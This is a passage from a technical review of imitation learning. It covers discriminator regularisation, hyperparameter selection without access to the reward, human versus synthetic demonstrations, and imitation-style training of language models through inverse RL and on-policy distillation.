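Eleven thinned locomotion demonstrations contain about 550 pairs, few enough for a network to memorise. A discriminator that memorises them can keep D close to zero for everything the agent does, and the reward then barely distinguishes the agent's better actions from its worse ones. Researchers therefore regularise the discriminator, restricting it so that it can't fit the data too closely.

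Two popular regularisers limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. *Gradient penalty* adds a term to the training loss that discourages steep slopes at points between expert and agent data. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each layer's weights so that no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, and *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights, are also regularisers and are standard in supervised learning.

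Orsini and colleagues found spectral normalisation the best regulariser overall, with gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. They had not seen dropout or weight decay in earlier work on adversarial imitation. Both worked best at unusual strengths, with dropout rates of 50% for the inputs and 75% for the hidden units, and weight decay far above the usual values. Regularisers mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks but made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where agents without one did very well.

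Without a regulariser, the discriminator has to learn very slowly. Its best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. The researchers suspect that slow learning itself acts as a regulariser. Someone testing an unregularised discriminator at an ordinary learning rate would probably conclude that it doesn't work.

This is relevant to Blondé and colleagues' claim that the method performs well only if the learned reward is locally Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its slope stays below some limit. They enforced this with a gradient penalty. In their theory, a reward without such a limit can make the slope of the predicted return explode, because variations compound from step to step. They qualified one version of the claim, saying that the method needed the constraint to learn anything on affordable hardware.

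Orsini and colleagues' agents learned quickly without any explicit regulariser on the four locomotion tasks that Blondé and colleagues had used. They attribute the difference from the earlier results to their wide hyperparameter search, since Blondé and colleagues had used a single set of hyperparameters. In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that the best regularisers in the large study limit the discriminator's slope explicitly and that dropout and weight decay limit it implicitly. Dropout at rate r, for example, multiplies each layer's maximum slope by 1 − r.

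The reply is convincing for dropout and weight decay, but it doesn't explain the good results with no regulariser. A small network that learns slowly may also stay smooth, so smoothness could still be necessary. The evidence does show that a gradient penalty is only one of several ways to get good results.

### Does adversarial imitation fail on Humanoid?

Dadashi and colleagues took DAC's poor results on Humanoid as a sign that GAIL-like methods are brittle. The large study gives a much broader view. These are the final scores on Humanoid across random settings:

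| Percentile of settings | Wide sweep | Pruned sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 95th | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 99th | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Maximum | 1.02 | 1.06 |

Adversarial imitation can match the expert on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon did so in 2016 with at least 80 demonstrations and 75 million steps. In the large study, 11 demonstrations were enough. One setting in 20 in the pruned sweep scored above 0.87, a return of about 7,900, in the same range as PWIL's.

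The wide sweep nevertheless supports the complaint about brittleness. Nine out of ten settings scored 0.06 or less, which is hardly better than moving at random. Pruning made good settings much easier to find, but the researchers pruned using the true return, which an imitator wouldn't normally have.

The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison between PWIL and adversarial imitation. Orsini and colleagues varied the learning algorithm, reward and regulariser, whereas Dadashi and colleagues' grid covered only DAC. The experts also came from different learning algorithms. The grid most likely missed the range of settings that perform well, since about 1% of its runs averaged above 1,000, while 5% of the settings in Orsini and colleagues' wide sweep finished above roughly 2,800.

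### Human demonstrations change the ranking

On door and hammer, Orsini and colleagues could compare human and synthetic demonstrations of the same task. Several of the best choices changed:

| Choice | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | AIRL | −ln(1 − D) |
| Discriminator input | States and actions | States without actions |
| Discriminator size | Of little importance unless very small | Smaller is better |
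| Regularisation | Helpful | More important |

With human data, the discriminator also worked better at a lower learning rate. The best regulariser was PUGAIL, a training loss that assumes some of the agent's steps are already as good as the expert's.

The researchers offer several explanations. People pause to think, so the most common action in a state may be to do nothing, while the action that matters is rare. A person's next action may also depend on more than the current state. The need for a small, heavily regularised discriminator suggests that a network can easily learn to rely on such quirks.

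Episode lengths also differed. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, but the agent's episodes always lasted exactly 200. The agent may therefore have to make the same movement at a different speed, which would explain why the expert's actions were unhelpful. For the same reason, it may be unable to match the human distribution exactly. The researchers suspect that −ln(1 − D) performs better because the Jensen-Shannon divergence limits the penalty for any mismatch. Survival bias can't be the reason, since the agent doesn't control the length of its episodes.

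These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them separately. It also covered only two human datasets, both for the same simulated hand, because the human data for pen was a single long recording. The mismatch in length comes from how this benchmark was built, and other human data may not have it. Kostrikov and colleagues successfully trained DAC on 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality with a simulated robot arm, but they had no synthetic demonstrations of those tasks for comparison. The two datasets show that a ranking based on synthetic data can fail on human data, but they don't establish which settings suit human data in general.

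The best agents trained on human data had final scores of 3.7 on door and 5.6 on hammer, several times the human average. That average was low, at 796 on door and 3,071 on hammer, compared with 2,882 and 12,794 for the synthetic experts, so the high scores don't show that the agents imitated people unusually well. The door task gives its highest reward when the door is fully open, and people sometimes stopped just before that point. Some of the hammer demonstrations probably failed altogether.

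On the scale of the synthetic experts, the same two agents would score about 1.1 and 1.4, close to the best agents trained on synthetic data. Each was the best result from more than 25,000 settings tried on its task, and 90% of settings scored no more than 0.25 on door and 0.46 on hammer. An agent that opens the door fully and holds it there collects more reward than the human demonstrators did, but it departs from their demonstrations.

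## Choosing a method and its settings without seeing the reward

Orsini and colleagues could pick the best of 25,000 settings because they scored every agent on the task's own reward. Someone with a real imitation problem can't do that, because imitation learning is meant for tasks with no known reward. Anyone who had the reward could train on it directly instead of imitating. Yet researchers usually tune these methods using the reward, which Hussenot and colleagues call a major flaw in how researchers evaluate imitation learning.

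A person can sometimes judge success instead, but judging hundreds of policies takes a lot of work. Hussenot and colleagues add that a biased judge or a poorly designed success measure can distort the choice of policy, much as a poorly designed reward distorts training.

### Four substitutes for the reward

The substitute that is easiest to compute is *action error*, the mean squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's in the expert's recorded states. Computing it doesn't require running the policy in the environment, so it can't measure what happens after the policy drifts away from those states.

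*State distance* is the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations, without regard to actions. Hussenot and colleagues scale each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 and approximate the distance with the Sinkhorn algorithm.

*Random network distillation* uses two randomly initialized networks. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on the expert's states. The trained network tends to predict badly on unfamiliar states, so a large error on the agent's states suggests that the agent is reaching states unlike the expert's. The error doesn't measure how often the agent visits each state, so an agent that held one of the expert's poses could score well.

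The *imitation return* is the total reward the agent receives from the imitation method, whether from a discriminator or from PWIL. Comparing it between runs is risky. Each adversarial run trains its own discriminator, and a policy may earn little because its discriminator is good. PWIL's reward is proportional to α, which the researchers varied from 0.5 to 10, so the same behaviour could score twenty times higher in one run than in another.

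### A hundred simulated practitioners

Hussenot and colleagues tested these measures on cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, using the five locomotion tasks and four hand tasks. For each method and task, they drew 100 random settings and trained each with five seeds, for a total of 13,500 agents. The adversarial imitation and PWIL agents each had a million environment steps. Training used 11 demonstrations per locomotion task and 20 per hand task, with five more held out.

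The researchers then simulated practitioners who could try only 25 settings. For each one, they drew 25 of the 100 settings, picked the agent that a given measure ranked best and looked up its true return. They did this 20 times for each seed, for a total of 100 simulated practitioners per measure.

State distance worked best for all three methods. Using it to choose both the method and its settings gave an average return close to the demonstrators' on both groups of tasks. Random network distillation did well on locomotion but less well on the hand tasks, perhaps because their starting states vary more. Imitation return was usually worse than action error. The researchers suspect that PWIL's greedy bound is loose on the hand tasks. Dadashi and colleagues had found it tight, but on other tasks.

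Selecting by action error tended to favour cloned policies even when another method was better, probably because cloning minimises that error. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares validation measures with the results of 930 runs on a low-cost robot arm, and notes that earlier work had found validation loss a weak guide to success. For policies that produce actions by gradually removing noise, validation loss and action error moved in opposite directions during training, so the choice among saved versions of such a policy could depend on which measure was used.

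On the hand tasks, each method did much worse when a substitute measure chose its settings than when the true return did. Published results tuned on the return may therefore greatly overstate how well a method would work for a user who can't see the reward. The gap can be this large even though agents chosen by state distance scored close to the demonstrators, because the true return can pick agents that score well above them. For example, cloning beat the expert on the pen task, which Hussenot and colleagues regard as an artefact of selection, since cloning only trains an agent to copy the expert.

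Measuring distance to held-out demonstrations worked about as well as measuring it to the training ones, so the researchers suggest using every demonstration for training. They also used each measure to choose among versions of the agent saved during training. With state distance, this early stopping almost always helped unless the task was already nearly solved, and the largest gains were for PWIL on the hand tasks.

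Every demonstration in this study was synthetic. Human demonstrations changed several of the best choices in Orsini and colleagues' study, and they could affect state distance too. For example, state distance would probably have given a worse score to the agents that held the door fully open.

In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-armed robot to fit a part with four holes onto four pegs, with about a millimetre to spare. Across six methods, they saw no clear relation between performance and Wasserstein distance to the expert, and the three methods with the highest returns were the furthest away. But they compared only the best policies from each method, all of which scored at least as well as the expert. State distance may still separate good policies from bad ones but be of little use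 for ranking good ones.

### Reusing settings from another task

Another option is to tune on a similar task whose reward is known. Hussenot and colleagues report results for every pair of tasks, with state distance deciding when to stop training. Averaging them gives these scores, where 1 is the demonstrators' return:

| Tested on | Settings chosen on | Cloning | Adversarial | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
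| Locomotion | The same task | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Locomotion | Another locomotion task | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Hand | The same task | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Hand | Another hand task | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Adversarial imitation loses almost half its score on locomotion when the settings come from another task. The researchers conclude that cloning's settings transfer best. That is true on the hand tasks, but on locomotion PWIL scores highest after transfer.

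In the published figures, cloning's settings transfer well from locomotion to hand tasks, with an average of 0.85, but not from hand tasks to locomotion, where the average is 0.37. The paper's text states the opposite.

Tuning on several tasks worked better than tuning on one, but settings chosen on all the other tasks in a group still did worse than settings chosen by state distance on the task itself. The advantage of transfer is that it doesn't require a new search.

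### A checklist for 20 demonstrations and no reward

Suppose someone has 20 recordings of a hand task and can run the agent, but has no reward. The results suggest the following procedure:

1. Train on all 20 recordings, without thinning them or holding any back.
2. Clone the expert with 25 random settings, varying the network size, learning rate and regularisation, and save several versions of each policy.
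3. Run each final policy for ten episodes and compute its state distance to the demonstrations. This takes 250 episodes, or about four hours at a minute each. Checking 20 saved versions of every policy would take 5,000 episodes, which is realistic only in a simulator.
4. Split the demonstrations into two halves and compute the distance between them, as a rough guide to how small the distance can get. Hussenot and colleagues didn't test this step. Use equal numbers of states in every comparison, because the estimate depends on sample size.
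5. If the best clone is still far from the demonstrations and a simulator is available, try PWIL and adversarial imitation too, and choose among all the policies by state distance. At a million steps per setting, 25 settings take 25 million steps for each method. On a physical robot, with 200-step episodes lasting a minute each, that would be 87 days of continuous running.
6. Retrain the chosen settings with a few new seeds, then watch the resulting policies. A low distance doesn't guarantee that the nail went in.

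If people made the recordings, the adversarial search should also include small discriminators and the reward −ln(1 − D).

### When practice is worth its cost

Geist had worked on a version of this question years earlier. In 2013, Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether it is worth estimating a reward at all, when one could simply copy the expert's actions. They proved that a clone's expected shortfall is at most

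2CRε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the clone's error rate on the demonstrated states, R is the largest size of the reward and γ is the discount factor. C equals 1 if the demonstrations cover states in the same proportions as the expert's long-run behaviour. With ε = 0.001, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20, and the highest possible return is 100.

The comparable bound for SCIRL, which estimates a reward, has a constant that can be larger than 1 and an extra term for estimation error. The bounds therefore suggest that estimating a reward only adds errors, but this evidence is weak, because a looser upper bound doesn't imply a worse result, and SCIRL's bound concerns the estimated reward instead of the true one.

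Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states each and compared cloning with two reward-estimating methods. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, cloning did better as the data grew. When rewards were rare, cloning got slightly worse and the other two improved. When the reward depended only on the state, both reward-estimating methods beat cloning. The researchers suggest that frequent rewards make planning ahead less important, which suits cloning because it only copies.

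They also changed the probabilities of moving between states after the demonstrations. When rewards were rare or depended only on the state, agents that re-optimised an estimated reward could beat a perfect copy of the original expert. However, these agents planned with full knowledge of the new probabilities, so the experiment did not account for the practice they would otherwise need. The advantage may also be smaller for PWIL, whose reward is based on the expert's path and not the goal of the task.

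The 2021 results on larger tasks are also mixed, with practice helping on locomotion but not reliably on the hand tasks. Cloning came close to expert performance on full recordings when the true return was used to choose both its settings and its stopping point. When state distance was used to choose the stopping point instead, cloning scored 0.55 on HalfCheetah and 0.65 on Humanoid, while both methods that practise scored above 1. On the hardest hand task, moving an object to a target, cloning scored 0.73, compared with 0.58 for adversarial imitation and 0.27 for PWIL.

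Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared seven methods on four locomotion tasks, with 20 trials to tune each. They recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. Their best method overall was GMMIL, which rewards a step for resembling the expert's steps and can subtract its resemblance to the agent's own. These are the mean returns, with the best of three adversarial methods shown for each task:

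| Task | Demonstrations | Learner with the true reward | Cloning | GMMIL | Best adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 571 | 936 | 629 | 591 | 499 |
| HalfCheetah | 787 | 1,299 | 509 | 226 | 24 |
| Hopper | 1,078 | 1,114 | 1,006 | 1,193 | 497 |
| Walker2D | 1,107 | 536 | 220 | 645 | 519 |

Cloning took 18 seconds to train on Hopper, while the adversarial methods took about 45 minutes. GMMIL took nearly an hour and used 14.5 gigabytes of memory, over twenty times as much as the adversarial methods.

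The recommendation is sensible as a first step, but the comparison puts adversarial imitation at a disadvantage. All the methods that learn by interacting with the environment used PPO, which Orsini and colleagues found needs many more steps than algorithms that reuse past experience. On Walker2D, PPO reached only half the demonstrators' return even with the true reward. Cloning also had plenty of data, because Arulkumaran and Lillrank kept one step in 20 from a dataset of a million, which would leave about 50,000 state-action pairs instead of the usual few hundred.

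Practice can also make a policy more robust. When Drolet and colleagues added strong noise to the two-armed task, the normalised score of ordinary cloning fell from 0.43 to −0.55, while adversarial imitation stayed at 0.43. But adversarial imitation needed 128,000 practice episodes per policy, which took about two days. Changing its tuned settings by up to 15% also lowered its average score to −1.35, while every other method stayed above 0.2. Two newer forms of cloning, which take in several past observations and output several actions at once, handled the noise about as well without any practice.

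### Researchers still tune on the true reward

Both of these comparisons used the environment's reward to choose settings. Arulkumaran and Lillrank did so even though they cite Hussenot and colleagues' paper on choosing settings without that reward.

A recent example is *SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026), which learns from recordings of mixed quality. It rewards well-coordinated movement, measured by how well a few patterns account for all the joint movements in a stretch of recording. One setting, η, controls how much the score also favours large movements, so that standing still doesn't score highest. Tanaka and colleagues tuned η by hand to make the score correlate as closely as possible with the true reward, and tuned the learning algorithms for the highest performance.

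SynIL beat cloning on eight of nine locomotion datasets and raised the success rate from 57% to 94% on a task in which a robot arm moves a can. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure still uses reward information. They point out that the same values worked across the different locomotion robots, so η may not need careful tuning. Choosing η on some robots and testing it on others would show whether it does.

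### Language models as imitators

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, ordinary next-token training is behavioural cloning. It trains the model to continue text that people wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Geist co-wrote two papers that apply ideas from imitation learning to this problem.

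Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add one term to the usual loss. For each recorded token they minimise

−log π + λ(v + log π − γv′)²

where π is the probability the model gives the token, and v and v′ are estimated values of the text before and after it. The squared term makes the model take later tokens into account when it learns the current one. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary next-token training. The method, a version of an algorithm called IQLearn, needs only the recorded text.

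Compared with next-token training, it brought small improvements on summarisation, translation and school mathematics, and larger ones in output diversity. Each update took 4% longer on the smallest model timed and 31% longer on the largest. Adversarial imitation was harder to use because it had to start from a model already trained in the ordinary way, and it was very difficult to stabilise on one family of models.

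Letting the model practise on its own text increased diversity further but hardly improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a wrong token stays in the text, so the model can't fully recover from a mistake. A leaning robot can return to the expert's stride, so it can learn more from practice.

Practice helped much more when an expert corrected it. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) trained small "student" models to imitate a larger "teacher". The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for every token, and the student learns to match them. This is close to DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. A teacher model can do this for millions of tokens, which would exhaust a human expert.

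The new method improved students that had already been trained to predict the next token. Its gains were 2.1 times those of standard distillation on fixed text for summarisation, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. With 5% of the summarisation data and no reference summaries, it beat standard distillation on the whole dataset. The teacher had only about three billion parameters, so these results may not hold for much larger models.

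Researchers are still investigating when this approach works. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines where it helps and where it hurts, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) studies how its training can go wrong. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) questions how much of the improvement comes from the teacher.
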